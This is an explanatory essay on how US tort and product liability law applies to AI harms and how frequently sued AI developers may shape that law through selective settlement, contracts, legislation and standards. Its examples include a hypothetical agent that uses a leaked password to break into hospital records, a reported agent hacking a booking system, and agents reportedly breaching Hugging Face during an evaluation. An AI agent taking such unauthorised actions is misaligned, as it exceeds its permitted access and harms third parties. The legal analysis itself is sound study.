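# How AI developers may shape the liability law that governs them

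## Who can be held liable when an AI system causes harm?

Liability law decides who pays when one party's conduct or product harms another. The United States relies heavily on it to govern advanced AI, because there is little federal regulation of the few companies that build the most capable systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the relevant rules belong to tort law, which covers wrongful harm between parties who may have no contract with each other. *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a Congressional Research Service primer for members of Congress, lists tort law's purposes as compensating the injured, deterring harmful conduct and punishing wrongdoers. Judges made most of these rules by deciding individual disputes, and they are now extending them to AI. A company that expects to be a defendant in many of those disputes has reason to care about the resulting rules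 as well as who wins each case, and it may be able to influence those rules.

### A break-in at a hospital

Suppose a flower shop uses an AI agent, a program built on a language model that can browse websites and carry out tasks by itself. An employee tells it to make sure the day's bouquets reach patients at the local hospital. The hospital does not give out ward numbers, so the agent finds a leaked staff password online, logs in to the patient records and crashes the system while copying the ward lists. The hospital works on paper for two days and loses income. One patient gets a drug late and suffers lasting harm.

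The company that trained the model is the developer. The shop, which adopted the model for its business, is the deployer. Often a software firm turns the developer's model into a usable agent for the shop, and that firm is a deployer too. The employee who typed the instruction is the user. The hospital and the patient are third parties, since neither has a contract with the developer.

The hospital could sue the developer, the shop or both. So could the patient, who might also sue the hospital for protecting its records with only a single password. The employee is another possible defendant, but rarely has enough money to be worth suing. The shop could sue the developer for supplying a dangerous tool, but the outcome would depend largely on their contract. Nobody can sue the agent, which is not a legal person and owns nothing.

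Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (August 2026) describes an Australian who asked an AI agent for a place in a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped someone else from the class.

### Negligence

Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls it the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. A claimant has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that the defendant breached it, and that the breach caused them damage.

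Everyone owes a duty of reasonable care to people whom their activities foreseeably expose to physical injury or property damage, even without a contract, so the patient should have little trouble establishing a duty. The hospital may have more trouble, because courts are reluctant to allow negligence claims for purely economic loss, such as lost revenue, and whether a crashed database counts as damaged property is open to argument. The hospital may therefore have a weaker negligence claim than the patient, even though the agent broke into the hospital's own computers. Ramakrishnan calls gaps of this kind a "remedial black hole". In Ramakrishnan's example, a careless developer's sales agent defrauds a customer, who cannot recover from the developer in negligence under standard doctrine.

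Breach means falling below the standard of care, the level of precaution that a court treats as reasonable. The American judge Learned Hand put the idea as an inequality in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Say that a check to stop the agent from using passwords nobody gave it would cost the developer $1 million, and that omitting it creates a 2% chance of a $100 million loss. The expected loss is $2 million, so omitting the check is careless. Juries seldom do this arithmetic. They hear experts and look at what the rest of the industry does. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, note that courts generally treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence.

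Causation has two parts. First, the harm must be one that would not have happened but for the breach, so the claim fails if the agent would have found another way in even with the missing check in place. Second, the link between breach and harm must be direct enough that a court thinks it fair to impose liability, which usually depends on whether the defendant could have anticipated the harm. Finally, damage means an injury that the law recognises. A patient whose drug came late but who suffered no ill effects would probably have no case.

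### Strict liability and defective products

Under strict liability, a defendant pays even if it took all reasonable care. One version covers abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a town. Courts consider how large the risk is, whether care can reduce it, how common the activity is and how much good it does. Van der Merwe and colleagues think training and releasing a very capable model might qualify, but courts rarely add activities to this category and seldom apply the rule to things that have left the maker's hands. Law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to extend strict liability to AI, at least if they see it as socially useful.

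Product liability is the likelier route. It makes commercial sellers answer for harm from defective products, and the claimant need not be the buyer. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of an open law textbook, reprints the scheme that many American courts use. It comes from a Restatement, a summary of judge-made law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, and it recognises three kinds of defect:

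- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, as when one truck leaves the factory with a bad bolt. It creates liability however careful the maker was.
- A design defect exists when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and its omission leaves the product not reasonably safe.
- A warning defect exists when reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and their absence has the same result.

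Only the rule for manufacturing defects is fully strict. The tests for design and warning defects depend on what was reasonable, so they are close to negligence. The hospital's lawyers would probably plead a design defect, since every copy of the model has the same flaw. As a safer design, they would point to an agent that asks permission before using a password it has found.

They would first have to show that the agent is a product. Many courts have limited product liability to tangible goods and treated software as a service or a set of ideas, but that is changing. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026) describes a ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a federal trial court treated a chatbot as a product for claims about its design, such as missing age checks, but not for claims about what it expressed. The court also allowed claims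 against Google, as the alleged maker of the underlying language model, on the theory that the model was a component. By that reasoning, the developer in the hospital example could be liable for a defective part even if a software firm had assembled and sold the agent.

Bystanders can have trouble recovering damages under product liability law. Some states ask whether a product was less safe than its consumer would expect. Ramakrishnan cites a 1998 decision in which a criminal had turned fertiliser into a weapon. The court dismissed the victim's claim because the victim could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. A hospital harmed by a flower shop's AI agent might likewise lose if the agent was as safe as the flower shop expected. Product liability also requires a sale or other distribution, so victims of an agent that escapes from the developer's own laboratory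 would have to rely on negligence claims.

### Several defendants, one loss

Suppose the patient's loss is $10 million and a jury puts 50% of the fault on the developer, 20% on the shop and 30% on the hospital. In a state with several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so if the shop is bankrupt, the patient can't recover its $2 million. In a state with joint and several liability, the patient can collect the whole $10 million from the developer, which must then pursue the others for their shares. Many states mix the two systems.

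The claimant's own fault also affects the award. If the hospital sues, most states would reduce its award by its 30% share of the fault, and some would award it nothing if its share were above half. Every defendant therefore gains by blaming someone else, and an AI supply chain includes many parties to blame, including the model maker, the cloud provider, the firm that customised the agent and the user who gave it the task.

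### How a case makes law

A jury's verdict settles only one dispute. A court, usually an appeals court, sets a precedent when it decides a question of law and publishes its reasons. Lower courts in the same state must then follow the ruling, and courts elsewhere may choose to follow it.

A Texas case in CALI's chapter shows that a dispute over a fairly small sum can set a rule for a whole state. After Tiburicio Ledesma's new Ford pickup hit two parked cars, a jury found a manufacturing defect and awarded $215,380. Ford appealed over the wording of the jury instructions. The standard Texas form did not require a manufacturing defect to be a departure from the maker's own specifications, and Ford warned in its brief that the form would stay in use in every such case in Texas until the court corrected it. In 2007 the Texas Supreme Court agreed with Ford, set aside the verdict and ordered a new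 trial. The definition Ford won would apply to every later manufacturing-defect claim in the state, against Ford or any other maker.

If Ford had settled with Ledesma, the old form would have stood. A settlement is a private contract in which the claimant drops the case for money, often in confidence, and the court makes no further rulings. Parties settle the vast majority of viable tort claims before judgment, which van der Merwe and colleagues see as a bottleneck on new law. The parties in *Garcia* also agreed to settle, in early 2026, so the ruling on chatbots as products remains one trial judge's view, which other courts can cite but need not follow.

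### Why autonomy strains the rules

If the shop's clerk had hacked the hospital to deliver flowers, the clerk would have committed a deliberate wrong, and employers generally pay for the wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. When an AI agent does the hacking, no human has chosen to break in. Some scholars would treat the agent like an employee and make the companies behind it pay for its "torts". Ramakrishnan objects that this leaves gaps, since a model that anyone can download no longer acts for its developer, and that it makes courts examine the model's conduct instead of the developer's. For example, if a model tells someone that a poisonous mushroom is edible because its developer carelessly gave it a bad database, the model itself may have behaved sensibly.

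Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, go further and reject the puzzle. They are writing about a breach in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People set the goals and the guardrails, they argue, and talk of "rogue" agents builds the company's defence for it. For negligence this seems right, because the breach of duty lies in what people did or failed to do beforehand. The difficulty is real, though, where a law requires knowledge or intent. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that the public-interest group suing OpenAI alleges that its staff caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". That is a good deal harder to prove than carelessness.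 (The group is not the victim, and it wants a court order to change OpenAI's practices rather than damages for a tort.)

California has dealt with part of the problem by statute. *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. So the developer in the hospital example could not defend itself by saying that the agent acted autonomously, but it could still argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

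Courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact chain of events. A developer could therefore be liable even though it cannot list in advance what a general-purpose agent will do, and neither it nor the shop predicted this break-in. Van der Merwe and colleagues discuss a similar case to the hospital one, in which a model hacks bank accounts after a user tells it to make money, and find it plausible that the developer would be liable. The Hugging Face breach makes it even harder to call an agent's hacking unforeseeable. But van der Merwe and colleagues also describe foreseeability as a pliable concept, and courts have sometimes found harm unforeseeable because they thought it unfair or unwise to hold the defendant liable.

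The hospital's biggest practical problem may be getting evidence. A modern model is a vast array of numbers that even its makers cannot read like ordinary program code, and the developer holds the test results, logs and internal warnings. Several government inquiries into the Hugging Face breach are under way, yet Nguyen and colleagues found that nearly everything the public knows about it comes from a few accounts, most of them by the two companies. A claimant can demand documents before trial, but this costs money. Ramakrishnan expects that victims of really egregious behaviour would usually find enough to reach a jury, but that the cost and uncertainty would lower their settlements and keep some from suing at all. He proposes letting juries infer carelessness from the malfunction itself. Anat Lior, another law professor, similarly told Axios that if a driverless car runs a red light, a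 court may infer fault without examining the software. The Texas court in Ledesma's case was stricter about products, holding that a malfunction alone does not generally prove a defect.

### American law in December 2026

The law that would govern the hospital's claim is still mostly state law made by judges, and it may vary by state. Courts have decided very few AI cases on the merits. Ramakrishnan found no state court that had clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. In August 2026 the Congressional Research Service reported that the health-related AI suits it surveyed were generally at an early stage, with no findings on the merits. Most other injury suits against AI companies are also at an early stage. State legislatures have added some provisions, such as California's section on autonomy. But under an order from President Trump, a Justice Department task force has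 existed since January 2026 to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy of a "minimally burdensome" national standard. In the European Union, a directive taking effect this month makes claims over defective commercial software easier.

### Four routes to influence

With so little decided, a company has room to affect what comes next, and it can do so through litigation, contracts, legislation and standards.

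In litigation, the developer chooses which cases to settle and which to fight or appeal, as Ford did. Van der Merwe and colleagues suspect that tort law is harder to capture than a regulator because many courts in many states make it, but they acknowledge that AI companies may have the resources to influence it across many of them. The developer can also shape liability less visibly through contracts. Its terms can cap what the flower shop recovers or send their dispute to a private arbitrator. The terms cannot bind the hospital, which signed nothing, but a promise by the shop to cover the developer's losses can change who pays the hospital in the end.

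Legislation can replace the judges' rules. A state legislature can narrow or widen liability, and Congress can override state tort law altogether, which lawyers call preemption. Standards also affect liability, though less visibly. When a court asks what a reasonable developer would have done about found passwords, it will look to industry practice and published safety standards, and much of the expertise needed to write those standards is held by employees of the companies the hospital would be suing.

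## Why would a company that is sued often be able to shape the law?

Ford could justify fighting over the wording of a jury instruction because it expected to face the same instruction again, while Tiburicio Ledesma presumably did not. In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, the American law professor Galanter (1974) built a theory of the legal system on this difference. He asked when litigation can make a society more equal, and argued that the system's structure often hinders this even if judges apply the rules impartially. The essay is openly speculative and draws on scattered studies rather than a test of its own.

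### Repeat players and one-shotters

Galanter defines a repeat player as a party that has been through many similar disputes and expects more, has little at stake in any one of them, and has the resources to pursue its long-run interests. Insurance companies and prosecutors are typical. A one-shotter goes to court once or rarely. Its claim is often large relative to everything it owns, as with an accident victim who can no longer work, or the claim may be too small to bring, as with the person an AI agent allegedly bumped from a fitness class.

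Small claims can matter a good deal in total. In *Economic Analysis of Litigation and the Legal Process*, Shavell (2003) imagines accidents that cost each victim $1,000, when suing would cost the victim $3,000. Nobody sues, so the people causing the accidents have no reason to spend the $10 that would cut the risk from 10% to 1%. Shavell adds that claimants also tend to ignore the value a precedent would have for others.

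The two types are the ends of a scale, and where a party falls on it can depend on the opponent. The hospital whose records the flower shop's agent crashed may well have defended dozens of malpractice claims, but it would be a one-shotter against an AI developer.

Galanter lists nine advantages of the repeat player, five of which help it do well in individual disputes. It can anticipate disputes, so it can draft the contract and keep the records that will matter later. It builds up expertise and spreads the cost over many cases. It gets to know court officials. (In one study Galanter cites, a court clerk was more receptive to creditors he saw regularly than to debtors, who were strangers.) It has a reputation to protect, which makes its threats believable. And it can risk total loss in one case because it cares about the average over hundreds, while a claimant with everything at stake has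 to be cautious.

Karnow illustrates the cost advantage in *Conflicts of Interest And Institutional Litigants* with a claim worth $80 on average at trial, where a trial costs each side $45. The claimant gains from any settlement above $35 and the defendant from any below $125, so the midpoint is $80. Later in the series, the defendant has already paid for its research and experts, and another trial costs it only $10. It will now pay no more than $90, so the midpoint falls to $62.50, although the claim is just as good.

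Karnow, a California judge, also cites the drug company Merck as an example of a reputation for fighting. Merck announced that it would litigate all of the thousands of suits over its painkiller Vioxx. Such a threat works best when nobody knows how many cases are coming. If everyone can see which case is the last, the company gains nothing by fighting it, with no later claimants to deter. The claimant before that then has no reason to believe the threat either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier claimant, back to the first.

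The other four advantages concern the rules. Repeat players can lobby for better rules, and their experience makes them persuasive. They can tell which rules will have practical effects and which will be only symbolic, so they can accept a symbolic defeat in exchange for something useful. For instance, a developer might not mind California's ban on blaming an AI system's autonomy, as long as it can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable. When repeat players get a favourable rule, they can spend what it takes to make it effective. In litigation, they can also give up money or effort in one dispute to get a better rule for later ones.

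A one-shotter has no later cases to consider, so it should be willing to give up a possible precedent for cash. A repeat player can therefore settle the cases it is likely to lose and take the promising ones to judgment or appeal. Galanter expects precedents to lean towards repeat players as a result, even if no judge favours them. His best example comes from Stewart Macaulay's 1966 study of disputes under the Good Faith Act between carmakers and dealers they had dropped. The carmakers could afford to spend $40,000 of lawyers' time on a case they could have settled for $10,000, because they wanted guidance for the future. They could settle with the dealers who had good facts and fight those who had bad facts, so the courts ended up with a run of cases that favoured the carmakers.

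Galanter does grant one-shotters an advantage. Since they don't expect to deal with the same opponent again, they can do as much harm as possible without fear of reprisal. They need the means to hurt the other side and must convince it that they will, so seeming irrational may help. For example, parents who blame a chatbot for their child's death might want a public judgment more than any sum of money, so a developer could not pay them to settle. But such people may be rare. Galanter cites a survey of Detroit residents in which only 4% of those whose most serious problem was an expensive purchase had wanted justice or vindication of their rights, though 31% of those whose most serious problem was discrimination had.

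He also notes three limits to the theory. Legal tradition and judges' own views shape the rules too. Companies do not always pursue their long-run interests, because employees make the decisions. Insurers, for example, took some large claims to trial when settling made more sense for the company, because approving a big settlement could damage an employee's career. And few lawsuits involve any disagreement about what the rule is. This last limit matters less for AI, where so little law is settled that a developer who wants to shape the rules has an unusually large number of them to try to shape.

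### When only one side cares about precedent

Economists came to a similar conclusion while asking why judge-made law so often seemed efficient, meaning that it maximised total wealth. *Common Law and Statute Law* (Rubin, 1982) restates a model Rubin first published in 1977, which does not depend on wise judges. In the model, an inefficient rule costs the people it hurts more than it gives the people it helps. If both groups expect more disputes of the same kind, the people it hurts have the stronger reason to keep challenging it, and courts eventually overturn it.

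How the law develops depends on which side expects to face similar disputes again. If neither does, neither invests in changing the rule, and it stays as it is. If only one does, that side spends more or keeps going back to court until it wins, and the law gradually shifts in its favor, whether or not the outcome is efficient.

Rubin uses car accidents as an example of balanced interests. Drivers expect few accidents, but an insurer handles many and is as likely to insure the claimant as the defendant, so it wants a rule that works well overall. His example of imbalance is pollution in nineteenth-century England. Early in that period, both sides in a typical nuisance dispute were landowners with similar interests, and victims could easily get a court order. By the end of the century, the polluters were mostly industrial firms with a lasting interest in the rule, the victims were individuals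 or landowners, and the precedents had moved in the firms' favour. The pollution example rests on a single historical study, and Rubin concedes that people may have been willing to tolerate the pollution in return for industry.

An AI developer looks more like the factory than the insurer. Although AI companies are sometimes victims, as Hugging Face was when OpenAI's agents broke in, a developer can expect to be the defendant far more often.

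Unequal stakes matter less when the two sides have a contract, because they can agree on terms that avoid a bad rule. Marco and Walsh (2006), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of Precedent*, model patent licensing and find that bargaining before a dispute offsets the effect of unequal stakes on how often parties litigate and who wins. This might apply to a developer and a large deployer that negotiates its terms, but it does not apply to the hospital, which never had a chance to bargain.

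Judges also shape precedent by overruling earlier decisions or distinguishing new cases from them. Gennaioli and Shleifer model this process and find that the law converges on efficient rules only in very special circumstances, but that it improves on average under more plausible ones. Rubin expects a party with a lasting interest in a precedent to give up on the courts and ask the legislature for a statute when the precedent is so well established that another lawsuit would probably only strengthen it.

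### Which disputes reach trial?

Leaving precedent aside for now, suppose a $5 million claim against a developer would cost each side $0.5 million to try. If both sides give the claimant a 70% chance of winning, the claimant expects $3.5 million from a trial, or $3 million after costs, and will accept any settlement above that. The developer expects to lose $3.5 million plus its own costs, so it will pay up to $4 million. Both gain by settling between those amounts. The same is true at any other chance of winning, as long as they agree on it.

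So why does anyone go to trial? The best-known answer, by Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, is that the two sides sometimes disagree about their chances. Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, give the model's condition for a trial as

Pc − Pd > (C − S) / J,

where Pc and Pd are the claimant's and the defendant's estimates of the claimant's chance, C is the two sides' combined cost of a trial, S is their combined cost of settling and J is the award. If settling is free, the $5 million claim goes to trial only when the claimant is more than 20 percentage points more optimistic than the developer.

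Priest and Klein imagine each dispute as a point on a line from very careful defendants to very careless ones, with the legal standard somewhere along it. Each side estimates where its case falls, with some error. Suppose the claimant places a case exactly on the standard, and the defendant places it one typical error towards the careful end. The claimant then puts its chance of winning at 50%, while the defendant puts the claimant's chance at 16%, and the gap is wide enough for a trial. If they disagreed by the same amount about a case far from the standard, their estimates might be 2.2% and 0.1%, and the case would settle. Trials therefore tend to involve close cases. As the parties' predictions get better, claimants should win about half of trials whatever the legal standard is, or less than half if the defendant has more to lose than the claimant has to gain.

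The idea that tried cases are not a random sample is well supported. In what Klerman and Lee call perhaps the best test, experts reviewed malpractice files and found that 10% of claims involving a medical error went to trial, compared with 23% of other claims. The prediction of a 50% win rate has done badly, and the evidence on unequal stakes is weak. Defendants might also win most trials because they have better information. In newer models, the better-informed side tends to win more often because it settles the cases it expects to lose. A developer holding the logs and test results would have that advantage even if it cared nothing about precedent, so a run of courtroom victories would not show that it was trying to shape the law.

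### Paying to avoid a precedent

Now suppose the claim depends on an open question of law in one state, where the developer expects 200 later cases of $5 million each. If the claimant wins, the ruling will raise the developer's chance of losing each later case by 5 percentage points, adding 200 × $5 million × 0.05 = $50 million to its expected losses. If the developer wins, its expected losses will fall by the same amount. The claimant has no stake in the later cases.

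If the claimant has a 70% chance, the most the developer would pay to avoid a judgment is, in millions of dollars,

3.5 + 0.5 + 35 − 15 = 24.

To settle, the company would pay up to the expected damages plus the cost of the trial, plus 70% of the $50 million it would lose from an unfavorable rule, minus 30% of the $50 million it would gain from a favorable one. The claimant still accepts anything above $3 million, so the case settles, possibly for several times what the claimant could have won in court.

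If the claimant has a 10% chance of winning, the sum is 0.5 + 0.5 + 5 − 45 = −39. The developer expects to gain $39 million by fighting, so it refuses any settlement. But it may not get a judgment, because the claimant expects to gain nothing from a trial after costs and might drop the case. The developer would be better off with a claimant who has a 30% chance. That claimant expects to gain $1 million after costs and so has reason to continue, while the developer still expects to gain $18 million from a judgment.

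The developer settles if the plaintiff's chance of winning is above 49% and holds out for a ruling if it is below. Both sides agree on the odds, so all of these disputes would have settled if there were no later cases to consider. The 200 later cases give the developer a reason to seek a ruling when it is likely to win, so those are the only disputes in which the court hears the question. Che and Yi found the same pattern in a formal model in 1993, as Karnow reports. They also found that the parties will spend more on early cases than those cases alone would justify.

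The $24 million is a ceiling, and probably too high, because it assumes that settling this case keeps the question away from the courts. Any of the next 200 claimants could raise it again. If all of them had equally strong cases and each got $13.5 million, the midpoint between $3 million and $24 million, the developer would pay $2.7 billion to avoid at most $1 billion in damages. Paying a premium makes sense only if the developer expects a weaker case to reach judgment first. Keeping the price secret also helps. Galanter assumed that settlements set no precedent, but he had heard that they worked somewhat like precedents in car-accident litigation, where lawyers shared information.

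Avraham and Rosen-Zvi (2025) argue in *The Problem of Biased Precedents* that selective settlement casts doubt on the social benefits of settling. They propose that someone who cares about the precedent, such as a charity or a state body, should insure claimants who turn down an offer and go on to judgment. Such insurance could be expensive. To guarantee the claimant in the 70% case $13.5 million, an insurer would expect to pay about $10 million, because it would pay the whole sum if the claimant lost and the $8.5 million shortfall if the claimant won.

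Outsiders to a lawsuit may also pay for a settlement to prevent a ruling. *Precedent Lost*, an article on such settlements, discusses *Smith v. Commissioner*, a tax-shelter case in which outsiders tried this and failed. AI developers might have a motive to try it too, because a bad precedent against one of them would hurt the others. There are also few enough of them to coordinate, and Galanter saw the ability to coordinate as a general strength of repeat players.

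### When one lawyer has 50 of the cases

Lawyers for injured people can be repeat players even when their clients are not. Suppose the claimant's lawyer expects to handle 50 of the 200 later cases. The rule is worth 50 × $5 million × 0.05 = $12.5 million to those clients. If the lawyer could bargain for all of them, the lowest acceptable settlement in the 70% case would rise from $3 million to $8 million. The developer would still be willing to pay up to $24 million, so the case would still settle, but probably for more. In the 10% case, going to judgment would cost the lawyer's clients $10 million on average. The lawyer would do better to drop the case or never take it, and the developer would lose its test case.

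But the dividing line hardly moves, because the developer still cares about the rule four times as much as the lawyer's clients do. If one lawyer had all 200 cases, the two sides' interests in the rule would cancel out. The settlement range would shrink back to $1 million, and the developer could no longer profit from picking its cases.

Legal ethics makes even the 50 cases hard to use. The client decides whether to settle, and a client offered $7 million on a $5 million claim will probably accept, whatever would be best for the lawyer's other clients. Galanter points out that sacrificing some cases for gains in others is good strategy for an insurance company's lawyer but unethical for a lawyer who represents injured individuals. The company's cases all belong to one client, so trading them off creates no conflict of interest between clients. Karnow thinks individual clients could often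 waive the conflict in writing, and might sensibly do so to get an experienced lawyer, but that this will often be impractical. Lawyers can still turn away weak cases at the start and organise with other lawyers.

### A claim that could ruin the company

AI developers fit much of Galanter's definition. They expect many lawsuits, and the largest have the resources to plan for the long run. They have less experience in court than an insurer, but they can hire law firms that have defended other industries. They may not meet his condition of having little at stake in each case. A $5 million claim is trivial to a leading developer, but if its agent shut down hospitals across a country, the resulting claim could bankrupt the company.

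Suppose someone sues for $20 billion with a 10% chance of winning, and everything else stays the same. The expected damages are $2 billion. The developer would still gain $40 million on average from the precedent, but that is only 2% of the expected damages. A company that cared only about its average outcome would still fight. But a company willing to pay at least 3% more than the expected damages to avoid a 10% chance of ruin would settle, although it would have fought the same case over $5 million. Galanter expected one-shotters with a great deal at stake to avoid the worst outcome rather than maximise their average gain, and a developer in a catastrophic case would behave the same way.

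The prospect of such a claim has the opposite effect on small cases, because the rules they produce would also apply to the large one. If the developer sees a 1% chance of a $20 billion claim, cutting its chance of losing that claim by 5 percentage points is worth another $10 million, on top of the $50 million from ordinary cases. It should therefore fight harder over the rules in minor disputes, before a major one arises. It also has a strong reason to lobby the legislature for a cap on damages, which could remove a risk that it cannot spread over a long series of cases.

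## Do frequent litigants really win more, and do they change the rules?

Galanter offered his theory as speculation, and other researchers have tested it mostly by counting who wins. Wins are fairly easy to count from court records, but the records seldom show why a company settled or what it hoped to gain from a ruling. The counts partly support him. Governments beat their opponents by a wide margin in most of the courts studied. Companies usually do better than individuals, but the margin is small and sometimes hard to tell from chance. There is much less evidence on whether companies also get better rules.

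### Sixteen state supreme courts

State supreme courts have the final say on most American tort law. *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead?* (Wheeler, Cartwright and colleagues, 1987) sampled 5,904 opinions from 16 of these courts, with 18 drawn at random from each court for every fifth year from 1870 to 1970. Law students recorded who the parties were and who won. The opinions rarely mentioned the parties' wealth, so the researchers ranked parties by type, assuming that a company is usually stronger than a person and a state government stronger than a company.

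Wheeler and colleagues compared parties by their "net advantage", the percentage of its own appeals that a party wins minus the percentage that its opponents win when they appeal against it. Raw win rates would have been misleading because these courts upheld about 60% of the decisions they reviewed, so a party that mostly defended appeals would win more often than one that mostly brought them, even if their lawyers were equally good. State and large city governments won 48.2% of their own appeals, while their opponents won 36.4% of appeals against them, a net advantage of 11.8 percentage points for the governments.

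When a stronger type of party faced a weaker one, the stronger won 42.0% of its appeals and the weaker 36.8%. That gap of 5.2 points is unlikely to be due to chance, but governments account for much of it. Business organisations had an advantage of only 1.8 points over individuals. The advantage was 5.2 points for railroads, banks, manufacturers and insurers, which the researchers singled out as likely repeat players. Insurers alone led individuals by 10.4 points, but there were only 124 such appeals, so that gap could be due to chance.

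Tort cases most closely resemble an injury claim against an AI developer. In these cases, businesses won 40.5% of their appeals against individuals, and individuals won 36.2% of their appeals against businesses. With 548 appeals, that gap too could easily be due to chance. After the Second World War, the slight differences in tort, property and debt collection cases if anything favoured the weaker side.

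Business organisations had a 16.3-point advantage over small proprietors, far more than over individuals. This fits the theory badly, because individuals should have done worst if resources decided appeals. Wheeler and colleagues suggest that the law or the judges may have favoured individuals somewhat. If so, the flower shop might do worse than the injured patient in an appeal against the developer, regardless of the terms of the shop's contract.

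### Governments and companies

In *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead over Time?* (1999), Songer, Sheehan and Haire applied the same measure to a random sample of published federal appeals court decisions from 1925 to 1988. They also collected earlier results from other courts. The table gives net advantage in percentage points.

| Court and years | Government | Big business | Other or all business | Individuals |
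|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 US state supreme courts, 1870–1970 | +11.8 | +6.4 | +3.1 | −1.5 |
| US federal appeals courts, 1925–1988 | +25.6 | not separated | −2.8 | −12.6 |
| US Supreme Court, 1953–1988 | +35.9 | −19.3 | −11.9 | −17.4 |
| Supreme Court of Canada | +20.4 | +15.0 | −5.9 | −9.6 |
| Supreme Court of the Philippines, 1961–1986 | −10.8 | not separated | −9.1 | +13.7 |

"Government" here means the national government, except that the state row covers state and large city governments and the Philippine row covers every level.

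Businesses had a negative score in the federal appeals courts partly because they often faced the government. Against individuals alone, they had an advantage of 6.3 points. The federal government had an advantage of 21.9 points over businesses and 34.5 over individuals. Hopeless criminal appeals inflate the last figure, but in civil cases the government's advantage over individuals was still 26.7 points.

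A government has advantages in court that a company lacks. Wheeler and colleagues note that much administrative law exists to protect the authority of elected governments, and that judges may feel bound to side with the government in doubtful cases. Governments can also be selective about which cases they appeal. In the state courts, large governments were the appellant in only 29% of their cases, compared with 57% for business organisations. Governments' record in court is therefore a poor guide to how an AI developer would do against an injured person.

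The figures for companies have a different weakness, because the "business" category mixes repeat players with firms that seldom go to court. This could hide a larger advantage for the frequent litigants. Songer and colleagues looked up 50 businesses from 1988 cases and found that only 24 had appeared in a federal appeals court in the previous five years. In a similar check of 30 cases, none of the individuals had.

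The gap between businesses and individuals also varied widely. Businesses led by 33.6 points in 1937–1945, when President Roosevelt was filling the courts with judges expected to sympathise with the weaker side. Individuals led by 6.4 points in 1961–1969. Litigation experience probably didn't change that fast, and the judges' politics would predict the opposite result for the earlier period. Small samples may partly explain the swings, since Songer and colleagues reported a figure whenever each side had brought at least ten appeals.

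Other countries' courts mostly show the same ranking. In the English Court of Appeal, governments had a 25-point advantage over companies, and companies had a 14-point advantage over individuals. The Philippines is the clearest exception. Haynie, whose study Songer and colleagues summarise, thought that courts in developing societies may side with poorer people to build their own legitimacy. In the United States, Brace and Hall's *"Haves" Versus "Have Nots" in State Supreme Courts* examined all 6,750 cases that state supreme courts decided in 1996 and concluded that a court's setting strongly affects how it treats disputes between unequal parties.

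### Lawyers and judges

Songer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of litigants' strength from that of judges' politics in 8,334 federal appeals. They ranked litigants on a four-step scale of individual, business, state government and federal government. Each step up, such as from individual to business, raised an appellant's odds of winning by 39%. Favorable judges helped more than one step did. The odds were 61% higher when most of the panel had been appointed by presidents whose party suggested the judges would dislike the decision under appeal.

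Good lawyers explain part of the rest. In *Party Capability and the U.S. Courts of Appeals*, Szmer, Songer and Bowie (2016) combined statistics with interviews of more than 60 federal appeals judges. They found that repeat players hire better lawyers and that those lawyers add to their success, even after allowing for the judges' ideology. However, in earlier interviews cited by Wheeler and colleagues, judges on one state supreme court said they rarely saw a large imbalance between the two sides' lawyers. Both findings could be right if the gap matters mainly in a minority of cases. Claimants can sometimes get skilled lawyers too, especially when a claim is large enough for a good firm to take it for a share of the award.

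### The cases that drop out

All these figures leave out disputes that ended before an appeals court ruled, and that can change a win rate a lot. Suppose a developer faces 100 claims. The claimant has an 80% chance of winning in 60 of them and a 20% chance in the other 40. If the developer fights them all, it should win 44. If it settles the 60 strong claims and fights the rest, it should win 32 of 40, or 80%, even though its lawyers are no better and the law is no more favorable to it.

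A low win rate would not rule out influence either, since a developer that litigates to shape the rules could lose most of its appeals and still benefit overall.

A party can choose which appeals to bring, but it has much less control over the appeals others bring against it. Wheeler and colleagues point out that large governments did unusually well in both, which suggests that careful selection doesn't fully explain their success. They admit that this inference fails if governments face more long-shot appeals than other parties, as they may well do from convicted criminals.

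Even perfectly measured win rates would not show how litigants change the law. Songer and colleagues counted a reversal as a win for the appellant whether the court announced a broad rule, a narrow one or none. Ford's victory over Tiburicio Ledesma, which changed a jury instruction for all of Texas, would therefore count the same as a reversal over an unpaid bill. A company could also lose an appeal but persuade the court to keep its reasoning narrow, and the researchers would record a loss. Wheeler and colleagues say they did not assess whether the courts' doctrines favoured the stronger side.

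### How workers won and left no precedent

The study closest to the question is Albiston's *The Rule of Law and the Litigation Process* (1999), which analysed judges' opinions under the Family and Medical Leave Act of 1993. The Act lets American workers take time off for a birth, an illness or a family member's care, and forbids employers to punish them for it. Like the law on AI today, it began with hardly any precedents. Albiston examined how settling some cases and not others affects what the law comes to mean. She calls the result the "paradox of losing by winning", because when a worker gets a good outcome, the case is often missing from the record that judges use to decide what workers' rights are.

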